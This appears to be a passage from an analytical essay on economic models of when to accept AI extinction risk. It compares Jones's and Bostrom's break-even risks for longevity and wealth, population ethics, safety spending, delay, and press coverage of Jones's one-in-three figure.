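To represent this, Bostrom applies to lifespan the same kind of formula that economists apply to consumption, so the value of a life is its length raised to a power below one. Health economics studies typically put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74 as his middle value. (He reports these exponents as curvatures of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.26, which measure how quickly extra years lose value and are separate from the γ for consumption.) With an exponent of 0.74, a life twice as long is worth 1.67 times as much, and a life 35 times as long is worth 14 times as much.

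Bostrom uses this formula mainly to study when to launch. The same exponents give break-even risks for a choice between launching now and never launching. The table shows these risks, assuming no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Gain in expected years | All years count equally | Exponent 0.85 | Exponent 0.74 | Exponent 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 88 | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
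| 40 to 60 | 33% | 29% | 26% | 23% |
| 100 to 200 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 36% |
| 40 to 1,400 | 97% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

The reductions are modest. With Jones's discounting, which turns 100 and 200 years into 50 and 66.7, the middle exponent lowers the break-even risk for a doubled lifespan from 25% to 19%. By contrast, raising γ from 1 to 2 cut the risk that 10% growth justifies from 36% to 4.9%. In these estimates, the value of extra years diminishes far more slowly than the value of extra consumption.

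However, the exponents necessarily come from people with ordinary lifespans. The table extrapolates from them to lives of 1,400 years, much as Jones's formula extrapolates from choices at present incomes to infinite wealth. The coin flip helps check whether an exponent is plausible. An exponent of 0.74 implies that people would risk a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which still sounds high. Someone who would risk only 10% has an exponent of about 0.15, at which living 1,400 years justifies a 42% risk and going from 80 years to 88 justifies little more than 1%.

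Even so, an exponent this low would not by itself put wealth ahead of longevity. Bostrom applies the exponent to quality-adjusted years (the number of years multiplied by how good they are), so it shrinks the value of a better life in the same way as the value of a longer one. Whichever benefit multiplies quality-adjusted years by more therefore stays ahead at any exponent. If every year counts equally, a singularity that makes each year 7/6 as good justifies a 14% risk, and a treatment that doubles lifespan justifies a 50% risk. With an exponent of 0.74, those risks fall to 11% and 40%.

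Bostrom also checks his results with an exponential formula that puts a ceiling on the value of a life, much as bounded utility puts a ceiling on the value of consumption. The acceptable risk again depends on how far below the ceiling people are now. In his calibration, with a 3% discount rate, the life people can expect without superintelligence has only about 7% of the greatest possible value. A planner that far below the ceiling can still accept a very large risk to get closer to it, whereas Jones's planner with γ = 2 is already at six-sevenths of the ceiling on flow utility.

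For greater wealth to outweigh longer life, extra years would have to lose value faster than extra quality of life does. Bostrom describes such a view, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. Someone who holds this view would see little benefit in Jones's extra century, and the case for taking a risk would depend on wealth, health and preventing early deaths.

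Bostrom rejects the full cup argument because he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of friends that usually come with it. A treatment that restored youth would remove many of these reasons for not wanting more years. His objection is weaker if a treatment only postpones death, since people might then spend much of the added time in poor health. Whether longevity outweighs wealth could therefore depend on the kind of treatment as well as the number of years it adds.

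He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. For those patients, excellent health would make a year at most about 9% better, so they valued time highly even in poor health. Family members and others who answered for the patients underestimated their reluctance to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less. These answers are evidence against the idea that life loses most of its value after 70, but they concern a single year near the end of life, and people might feel quite differently about a second century.

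## How should future people and the end of humanity be counted?

Most of the people who would live a second century have not been born yet. They count for little in Jones's baseline, where an effective discount rate of 2% a year gives welfare a century from now only 14% of the weight of welfare today. Jones therefore repeats his singularity calculation for a planner who cares much more about the distant future, lowering ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%.

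| Curvature | Singularity alone, ρ − b = 1% | Singularity alone, ρ − b = −0.45% | Singularity and halved death rate, ρ − b = 1% | Singularity and halved death rate, ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| γ = 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| γ = 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

With γ = 2, the patient planner accepts less than half as much risk for infinite wealth alone, but three times as much if the death rate also halves.

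Wealth loses value because, as before, a patient planner gains little from reaching the ceiling on utility sooner. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the risk worth taking for a singularity, because the planner would be staking an almost endless future on a finite improvement. Jones compares this result to *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for giving great weight to future generations.

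Longer lives gain value because the death rate is part of the discount rate. AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% (−0.45% + 1%) to 0.05% (−0.45% + 0.5%). At these rates, an endless run of equally good years counts as 182 years without AI and 2,000 years with it. AI therefore makes the future eleven times as valuable, so the planner accepts any extinction risk up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

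The 91% is so high partly because Jones chose a value of ρ − b close to −0.5%, at which the effective rate with AI would be zero and the future would have infinite value. With constant consumption, halving the death rate justifies a risk of 67% if ρ − b is −0.25%, and 50% if it is zero.

A less patient planner accepts much less risk. If ρ − b is 3%, the planner accepts a risk of 17.8% instead of 29.0% in exchange for 10% growth and a halved death rate. For growth alone, the planner accepts 5.7%, so longer lives still account for most of the total.

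Real people are often far more impatient than that. *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner's study of how extinction risk affects discounting, cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, although the estimates varied widely with context. At an effective rate of 33% and a γ of 2, a halved death rate would justify a risk of only 1.5%, while infinite consumption would justify 13.5%. Growiec and Prettner put the usual rate in macroeconomic models at around 5%, which is roughly where the two benefits justify the same risk. Jones's ranking therefore holds only if the planner is more patient than those in most macroeconomic models.

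### Where the extra people come from

The 91% reflects population growth as well as patience. If births stay at 1% of the population each year, halving the death rate makes the population grow by 0.5% a year forever. This growth almost offsets the patient planner's discount rate, ρ, of 0.55%, so half of the welfare in this future comes more than 1,380 years from now, when there would be about eight trillion people, 1,000 times as many as today.

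Jones raises this concern himself and uses an example to show that it "is not important". The example has no discounting and a fixed number of births, and in it doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. With 100 million births a year, the population would be 10 billion if people lived for 100 years and 20 billion if they lived for 200. Once it reached 20 billion, it would stop growing.

The example shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even without endless population growth. But the size of that risk still depends heavily on the assumption about births. The next table applies three assumptions to a halved death rate, with constant consumption and a population that would be stable without AI. The last row shows the risk worth taking for infinite consumption with no change in the death rate.

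| What happens to births | ρ = 2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay at 1% of the population | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| The same number of people are born each year | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| They fall by as much as deaths | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Singularity alone, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

If the number of births per year is constant, the patient planner's break-even risk drops from 91% to 32%. It rises toward 50% as ρ approaches zero, whereas with a constant birth rate it would reach 100% before ρ fell below 0.5%.

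If births fall by as much as deaths, longer lives justify no additional risk. Jones's formula depends on births and deaths only through the difference between their rates, b − m, so an equal fall in both leaves total welfare unchanged. The same number of people are alive at every date, and each is as well off as before. With γ = 2 and Jones's other baseline values, the break-even risk for 10% growth and a halved death rate returns to 4.9%, the same as for growth alone, so longer lives are worth less than greater wealth in this case.

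This could happen if limited space or resources held the population at a fixed size. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a singularity, since a society with infinite consumption should be able to support more people. But it could also happen without a limit, if people who expected to live for 200 years had children at half the yearly rate. A smaller drop in births would also affect how much risk is justified. If births fell by half as much as deaths, 10% growth and a halved death rate would justify a risk of 17.0%.

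### One long life or two shorter ones

Philosophers have also debated this trade-off between births and longer lives without reference to AI. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a pill greatly prolongs middle age and population control keeps numbers stable, so half as many people are born as would be without the pill. The philosopher Russell Blackford puts numbers on the comparison. One billion people who live for 150 years, with 4.5 units of happiness a year, enjoy 675 billion units in total.

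Two billion people who live half as long live the same total number of years. Their total happiness is greater as long as each year is worth more than 4.5 units. So if the added years are even slightly worse than ordinary ones, someone who cares only about total happiness should oppose the pill. Blackford thinks that Singer is wrong about life extension and that total happiness is the wrong test.

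Lewis goes further in *How much life does a man need?*, arguing that extra years add more value when they create new lives than when they extend lives already worth living. He concludes that if the universe can support only a limited number of years of life, creating people should take priority over extending their lives.

Bostrom's formula for the diminishing value of extra years gives some support to this view. With his middle exponent of 0.74, a life of 200 years is worth 1.67 times as much as a life of 100 years, while two separate lives of 100 years are worth twice as much. In a population of fixed size, longer lives mean fewer births, so doubling lifespans would reduce the total value of people's lives by about a sixth. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the 1.67 only to 1.87, which is still less than 2. Bostrom does not use the formula this way, since he leaves future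 people out of his calculation. Within one person's lifetime, the diminishing value of extra years only modestly weakens the case for longer lives, but it can reverse that case when longer lives mean fewer births.

*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares two futures in which every year of life is equally good. In one, five billion people live for 100 years and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, ranks these two equally. Jones's planner is likewise indifferent when births fall by as much as deaths.

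Many people nevertheless prefer the longer lives, and some moral theories support that preference. Average utilitarianism does if it averages over whole lives, because each life contains twice as much welfare. Averaging over the people alive at each moment removes this advantage, because replacing fewer of them doesn't raise that average. Arrhenius rejects average utilitarianism because it implies that creating very bad lives can be an improvement if they raise the average.

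Critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, also favors longer lives. It subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding the lives up, so the deduction applies twice to two lives of 100 years but only once to one life of 200 years. In Jones's setting, this would restore a case for longevity even with a fixed population. If the critical level were 40 good years, a life of 100 years would contribute 60 and a life of 200 years would contribute 160. A population of the same size would contain half as many of the longer lives over time, so its total value would rise by a third, which would justify an extinction risk of 25% without discounting. A critical level of 20 years would justify a risk of 11%.

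But Arrhenius thinks the critical level would have to be higher still. He imagines a couple who can either give their existing child 80 very good years, or have a second child who gets 80 years while the first dies at 41. With a critical level of 40, the first option is worth 80 − 40 = 40, and the second is worth (80 − 40) + (41 − 40) = 41. Under the theory, the couple should therefore have the second child, which most people would find wrong. Raising the critical level avoids this result but creates a worse one. Lives below the critical level count against a population even if they are well worth living, so a large enough number of them would count as worse than a population of people who suffer terribly.

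A high critical level would also make extinction look less bad, because the planner would put less value on the lives that extinction prevented. At a critical level of 100 years, a future of ordinary 100-year lives would have no value.

Arrhenius considers another defense of longer lives, on which a future is worse if it leaves people worse off than they could have been. On this view, people who miss their second century have a complaint, but people who are never born don't. He finds this defense more promising, but argues that it also has implications we should reject. These arguments leave open whether longer lives are better than more lives, so a planner who adds up welfare in the usual way can't simply assume that they are.

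### Counting only people who already exist

The conflict between longer lives and new lives disappears if people who do not yet exist do not count. Bostrom distinguishes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, from an "impersonal" one, which also includes everyone who might exist later. He uses the person-affecting perspective and notes that extinction becomes a central concern under the impersonal one.

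A planner who counts only the living does not treat a fall in births as a loss. In Jones's model, where the death rate is the same at all ages, halving that rate then justifies the same risks as in the table's row for a fixed number of births: 17% at a discount rate of 2%, 25% at 1% and 50% without discounting. Infinite consumption justifies only 4.8% without discounting when γ is 2. Longer lives outweigh greater wealth most clearly under this way of counting, because the result does not depend on how many children people have.

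It also leaves out most of what extinction could destroy. A planner who counts only people now alive ignores all welfare after the last of them dies. If the planner instead counts everyone equally, however far in the future they live, extinction could eliminate an almost unlimited number of lives. For such a planner, if the population could not grow, neither longer lives nor infinite consumption would justify any permanent risk of extinction.

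The discounted sum in Jones's model lies between these positions. It includes future people but gives them less weight the later they live, and the earlier results show how much the discount rate matters. The next hundred years carry 86% of the weight at the baseline rate of 2%, but only 42% at 0.55%.

### One extinction against eight billion deaths

None of these planners gives extra weight to everyone dying together. Jones concedes in his conclusion that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. He adds that many people instinctively consider the extinction risk worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

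Part of that instinct can be explained without a new moral principle. In Jones's formula, the population never recovers from a sudden loss, because its growth rate stays the same. If 10% of people died, there would be 10% fewer people at every later date, so the loss is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. In reality, survivors could have more children. If the population returned to its previous size after 50 years, the deaths would reduce total welfare by 6.3% at a 2% effective discount rate, and by only 2.4% at 0.55%. A 10% chance of extinction reduces expected total welfare by 10% at both rates, because nobody would be left to rebuild the population.

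In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner make a similar distinction. They write m for the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes, M for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct, and b for the birth rate. They then derive the discount factor, which is the weight next year's welfare gets relative to this year's, for different ways of counting.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount factor | With a constant population |
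|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| A family line, or all of humanity in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| A genetic lineage | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) |

For a selfish person, only the total chance of dying matters, so a lower ordinary death rate, m, makes up for extinction risk, as in Jones's simpler model. For a family whose size stays constant, m no longer matters because children replace the people who die, but extinction risk still does because no children survive it. The genetic lineage falls between these two cases because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully replace one death. The number α, between 0 and 1, represents this loss.

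Suppose AI lowers the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%. This would compensate the selfish person for an annual extinction risk of about 0.5%, and the lineage with a constant population for a risk of about 0.25% if α were one-half. It would not compensate the family for any extinction risk, which restates the result for births and deaths falling together.

The distinction has precedents in evolutionary economics. Growiec and Prettner cite Arthur Robson's 2001 argument that an individual gamble is better than a shared one with the same odds, and later work by Robson and Larry Samuelson (2009 and 2010) on how evolution shapes preferences under both kinds of risk. An extreme example shows why the individual gamble is better. Suppose each person in a large population has an even chance of leaving no children or leaving enough to replace themselves four times over. If the outcomes are independent,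 the population doubles every generation. If everyone shares the same outcome, the population has a one-in-two chance of extinction each generation and a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten generations.

The average population after ten generations is the same under both gambles, because the rare population that survives the shared gamble would be over a million times its original size. A planner who maximizes expected total welfare would therefore be indifferent between them. Evolution would not favor them equally, because almost every lineage that took the shared gamble would have died out. This may explain why people fear a shared catastrophe more, but a planner should not necessarily adopt a preference just because it evolved.

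The distinction also matters for the other dangers that AI might reduce. In their paper on p(doom), Growiec and Prettner described fewer pandemics and nuclear wars as equivalent to Jones's lower death rate. The reasoning in *The Paradox of Doom* implies that the two are equivalent only for a selfish person. Births can replace people who die of cancer but cannot restore an extinct species, so reducing other extinction risks keeps its value even when the population is fixed. If AI removed a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a planner who otherwise discounted the future at 2% a year would accept a one-time 4.8% risk of extinction from AI, and one who otherwise discounted at 0.1% would accept a 50% risk.

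The paradox in the title is that taking extinction more seriously can weaken the incentive to prevent it. A higher chance of extinction makes people less patient, and so less willing to pay now for benefits later. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a specific measure would lower the risk. They do not test their theoretical argument on data.

Jones's planner would react similarly. If humanity faced an extra extinction risk of 1% a year with or without AI, the effective discount rate would rise by one percentage point, and the planner would put less weight on the distant years in which longer lives bring their benefits. At γ = 2, the one-time risk justified by 10% growth and a halved death rate would fall from 29.0% to 21.6%, while the risk justified by growth alone would rise from 4.9% to 5.5%.

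None of these calculations puts a price on the instinct that ending humanity is bad in itself. A simple way to do so is to count extinction as k times as bad as losing the welfare people would have had without AI. If G is the proportional gain in welfare when AI succeeds, the break-even risk is

δ* = G / (G + k)

When k is 1, this is the usual formula. The table shows what happens when extinction counts for more. The first two rows use γ = 2 and Jones's baseline, and the last two use Bostrom's way of counting years.

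| What AI brings | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% growth and a halved death rate | 29.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |
| 60 remaining years instead of 40 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,400 remaining years instead of 40 | 97% | 94% | 77% |

A higher k lowers every break-even risk, but it cannot change the ranking of longevity and wealth, because whichever raises welfare more still justifies the larger risk. It can, however, make either gain too small to justify a given risk. For example, a planner who regards extinction as ten times as bad as Jones does would reject an AI with a 5% risk even if it halved the death rate. A gain as large as Bostrom's, which multiplies a person's remaining years by 35, outweighs even a large penalty.

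### The dispute over Bostrom's perspective

Bostrom's decision to count only existing people drew strong objections, partly because his earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight. In a note introducing the paper online, he says he had planned to include an impersonal analysis but set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer. He adds that this future work "might never get done".

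In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom published the half of the analysis that favors building superintelligence soon and postponed the half that might oppose it, possibly until it is too late to matter. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement of his perspective "a kind of deniability clause". If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that they are only what follows from one moral view.

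That is close to the reply Bostrom gave on the forum LessWrong, independently of any exchange with Haggstrom. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where different moral theories each have some influence on a decision. He therefore thinks it is worth working out what the stance implies. He noted that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal perspective, and that philosophers routinely explore positions this way.

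One forum critic argued that the choice of framework predetermines the conclusion. The critic reasoned that if society should gamble almost anything to give the present generation very long lives, and only AI can provide them, then of course society should gamble on AI. The critic wanted the paper to state this assumption at the start and show how much the conclusion depends on it. Bostrom replied that the assumption was already in the title, which refers to "Existing People". The critic rejected this reply because existing people can care about the future of humanity.

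Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that a count of healthy years omits other things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. This omission is a more serious problem for Bostrom's calculation than the omission of future people, because it arises even if only the living count. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that concern for children favors a later launch of superintelligence, while concern for parents favors an earlier one. In the paper, he suggests that these effects might roughly cancel. He said that the preference for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

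Haggstrom objects that the cancellation works only among people who are alive now. Future generations cannot want an earlier launch for his sake, so nothing offsets his concern for them. He also predicts that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, but it is consistent with Bostrom's remark that few people would risk death on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Haggstrom would want consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

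Someone who is only just willing to give up the rest of their life to guarantee humanity's survival counts extinction as twice as bad as their own death, so k in the formula is 2. If superintelligence offered 1,400 years of life, this person would still accept a 94% risk, as long as they valued every extra year equally. If it offered 60 years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have, they would accept at most a 20% risk, compared with 33% for someone who counts extinction as no worse than their own death. The preferences that Kulveit and Haggstrom describe therefore make the most difference when the gain in lifespan is modest.

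Bostrom also defended his perspective by comparing it to how governments behave. He argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. A critic cited climate policy, which covers decades, and rules for storing nuclear waste, which cover hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on either, and that many leave large debts to later generations. In his view, they act more to benefit existing citizens than to benefit all possible future people equally.

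He is probably right about that comparison, but it does not justify leaving out future people altogether. As the critic replied, caring less about future generations is different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. Even if each future person is given only a small weight, extinction can be a large loss if it prevents enough people from living.

Bostrom notes in a footnote to the paper that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On a strictly person-affecting count, which gives no weight to future people, a 50% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of half of humanity. Anyone who gives even slight weight to later generations has a reason to distinguish the two outcomes, because in the second case four billion people would survive to continue the species.

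## Does a high break-even risk mean the risk should be taken?

All the break-even risks so far come from comparing only two options, using the AI now or never using it, but they can easily be read as recommendations. The forum post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) collects published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which have a median of 25%. The break-even risk is higher than that in most of the post's versions of Jones's model, so harsimony asks whether the planner would accept going ahead with AI as it is.

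The planner would accept any risk below break-even if the only alternative were to give up AI for good. But at the break-even risk itself, AI brings no net benefit. In Jones's baseline with γ = 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and 458 if AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate without causing extinction. Expected welfare with AI is 325 at the break-even risk of 29.0%, 366 at a 20% risk, 412 at 10% and 453 at 1%.

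Removing one percentage point of risk adds about 4.6 to expected welfare, or 1.4% of the welfare society has without AI. So a planner who faces a 20% risk should prefer this AI to none, but should also look hard for a way to get the same AI at a 10% risk.

### Paying for a safer AI

One way to reduce the risk is to spend money on safety. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, far less than the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life.

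In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and cut economic activity so much that GDP fell by nearly 4%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If reducing the risk from Covid-19 was worth 4% of GDP, it might be worth spending a similar amount to reduce the larger risk from AI.

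Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model he built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

In the new model, people spend a fixed share of their income on safety each year for a decade, and then face the whole extinction risk at once. If they spend x, the risk is

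δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The value of life is $10 million, γ is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

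The March 2025 draft by Jones gives these results.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly in runs where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

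These shares look too high by the draft's valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life that remains after the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 40% of one year's GDP. By his calculation, removing the entire half point of risk that spending can eliminate would be worth 60%.

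The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the value of life ten times too high. When both are measured in years, the baseline justifies no spending, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Some spending is worthwhile in roughly one in six simulations, or about half if the risk can be as high as 10%. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the original figures.

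Spending is still justified after the correction if AI is as dangerous as the surveyed researchers think. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile once the extinction risk is above about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP a year.

How well safety spending works is also a guess. In the baseline, spending $100 billion a year for ten years, about a third of 1% of US GDP annually, would remove only about 2% of the removable risk. If safety research were two and a half times as effective, the baseline would again justify some spending even at a 1% risk.

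The baseline also leaves out any gains in longevity from AI. Jones uses the ordinary $10 million value of life and calls this conservative. The simulations account for longer lives only loosely, as one possible reason for values of life as high as $15 million. Including them fully would strengthen the case for safety, because the prospect of longer lives makes each reduction in extinction risk more valuable, even though it also makes a large gamble acceptable. In the 2023 model, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 3.4 units of welfare if AI brings only 10% growth, and 4.6 if it also halves the death rate.

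### Waiting for a safer AI

Society could also delay the AI while researchers make it safer. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% today and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. At a 2% effective discount rate, getting the benefits of AI a year later lowers welfare by about 9.0 units if the AI works, or 7.2 after allowing for the 20% chance that it kills everyone. But waiting also gives people an ordinary year, worth 6 units, and lowers the risk by about two percentage points, worth 9.2. These gains total 15.2 units, about twice the loss, so waiting is clearly better.

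The planner in this example should wait about 13 or 14 years, until the risk is down to 5%. Waiting gives an expected welfare of 405, compared with 366 for immediate use. If the risk started at 10%, the best wait would be about six years. If it started at 5%, the planner should use the AI immediately.

The next table shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, using Jones's baseline with γ = 2.

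| Yearly fall in extinction risk | 10% growth alone | 10% growth and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of its current level | 2.8% | 9% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 3% |
| *Break-even risk, for comparison* | *4.9%* | *29.0%* |

Longer lives still justify about three times as much risk as growth does. But all the figures are far below the break-even risks, and the gap can be even wider for a patient planner. If ρ − b is zero instead of 1%, the break-even risk for growth and a halved death rate rises from 29% to 52%. With safety improving by a tenth a year, that planner would still wait until the risk had fallen to about 5%. Greater patience makes a successful AI more valuable, which raises both the loss from delay and the benefit of making the AI safer.

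Bostrom asks the same question for people now alive and finds that the best delay is typically under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. He often favors developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Waiting can help even if the AI gets no safer, as long as people learn whether it is dangerous. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that it can be better to adopt a technology with large costs and benefits later if its costs are irreversible. When a society can undo the harm, it can learn by using the technology and stop if things go badly, but it can't do that after extinction.

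For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is certain to kill everyone and an 80% chance that it is harmless, and that ten years of study would show which. Using it immediately gives an expected welfare of 366. Waiting and then using it only if it is harmless gives 410, even though the study does not make the AI any safer. The planner would be willing to wait up to about 43 years for the answer.

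Ten years of study might settle nothing. The gain from a delay depends on what people learn or fix in the meantime, and without progress on safety, a delay only postpones the benefits. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, some of whom a successful AI might have saved. The planner's calculation includes those deaths, because the death rate stays at 1% until the AI arrives.

These calculations also assume that one planner controls the technology. If one company waits and a less careful rival does not, the delay may leave the extinction risk unchanged or raise it. Jones lists competition and racing between developers as open questions in his 2025 slides. In his draft, he writes that AI companies do not bear the large harms they impose on others, so he expects the outcome to be inefficient without government intervention. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to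 fund safety research.

### Taking the gamble more than once

If developers release a series of increasingly powerful systems, society may face several one-time risks. A planner who accepted a 29% risk three times would leave humanity with only a 36% chance of survival. If the three systems together brought 10% growth and halved the death rate, the planner would accept at most a 29% risk for all three combined, or about 11% for each.

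harsimony worries about repeated decisions for a related reason. An AI able to double lifespans could surely raise the birth rate too, harsimony argues, and with fast enough population growth Jones's planner would accept almost any risk. Any society that kept making such bets would eventually lose one.

To make the planner more cautious, harsimony tries formulas in which each additional person adds less to total welfare than the one before. The post compares four versions of the model, assuming the population grows 1% a year without AI and 2% with it.

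| Version of the model | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| Faster population growth, everyone counts equally | 52% |
| Faster growth, logarithmic value of population | 36% |
| Faster growth, value of population levels off more quickly | 8% |

The 36% figure is less cautious than it looks, because harsimony sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the mathematics. This moves the zero point of the utility function, which matters when weighing a gain against extinction, although harsimony justifies the choice by saying that shifting a utility function makes no difference. With the actual population of about eight billion, faster population growth on its own would justify a risk of no more than about 2%. The table is therefore better evidence that population assumptions matter than that any one of its figures is right.

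The planner cannot wait in any of the four versions, but harsimony cites an argument by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks it takes shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite. A society that applied the same high cutoff to every new system would not meet that condition.

### Medicine that would arrive anyway

Longer lives count in favor of a risky AI only if people could not get them more safely. Suppose that ordinary research, or a safe AI built only for medicine, would lower the death rate from 1% to 0.75%. With γ = 2 and 2% growth, total welfare without the risky AI is then

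7/0.0175 − 1/0.0375 = 400 − 26.7 = 373.3

instead of 325. The risky AI still brings 10% growth and a death rate of 0.5%, so welfare with it is 458 as before. The break-even risk falls from 29.0% to

1 − 373.3/458 = 18.5%

The safer medicine provides half of the fall in the death rate, which reduces the acceptable risk by more than a third. If it provided the whole fall, only the extra growth could justify taking the risk.

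| Death rate without the risky AI | Welfare without it | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 325 | 29.0% |
| 0.75% | 373.3 | 18.5% |
| 0.5% | 438.1 | 4.3% |

Jones's slides include focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, among their suggested safety strategies. If the risky AI carries a 20% chance of extinction, its expected welfare is 366, which is better than the original baseline of 325 but worse than the narrow system's 373. The planner would choose the narrow system even if it carried an extinction risk of up to about 1.9%.

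A death rate of 0.75% is ambitious for ordinary medicine, since it would raise life expectancy by a third. The fall to 18.5% also assumes that ordinary medicine would provide some of the same treatments as AI. AI might instead halve whatever death rate medicine had reached, from 0.75% to 0.375%, and the break-even risk would then be 25.4%.

Waiting also does less harm when ordinary medicine improves, because fewer people die in the meantime. If safety improves by a tenth a year and the baseline death rate is 0.75%, the planner would wait until the risk had fallen to about 3.4%, instead of 5%.

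### The one-in-three figure in the news

Jones's work reached a much wider audience in June 2026, after news that he was joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Miotti (2026) quoted a sentence from the 2023 paper in a post on the social network X, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*. The sentence was about accepting a one-in-three chance of ending human existence in return for living standards 55 times as high, and the post included its opening condition, "with log utility".

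Some news reports left it out. The Argentine site Info San Pedro, which cites the Financial Times for its account of Jones's views, began the quotation after those words. It explained that the paper was a theoretical exercise and not a prediction, but it described 40 years of danger at 1% a year as a scenario Jones had set up. In his model, the log planner chooses to run the AI for 40 years. On 1 July, the headline of an article in the Ukrainian outlet Focus called the figure an "acceptable" 33% probability of human extinction (Коваленко, 2026, *"Приемлемая" 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*).

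The result depends heavily on the assumption of log preferences. In the same model, a planner with γ = 2 accepts a total risk of only 4%. Jones had included this condition when he described the result to Gilson in 2024 for SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, referring to "people with log preferences".

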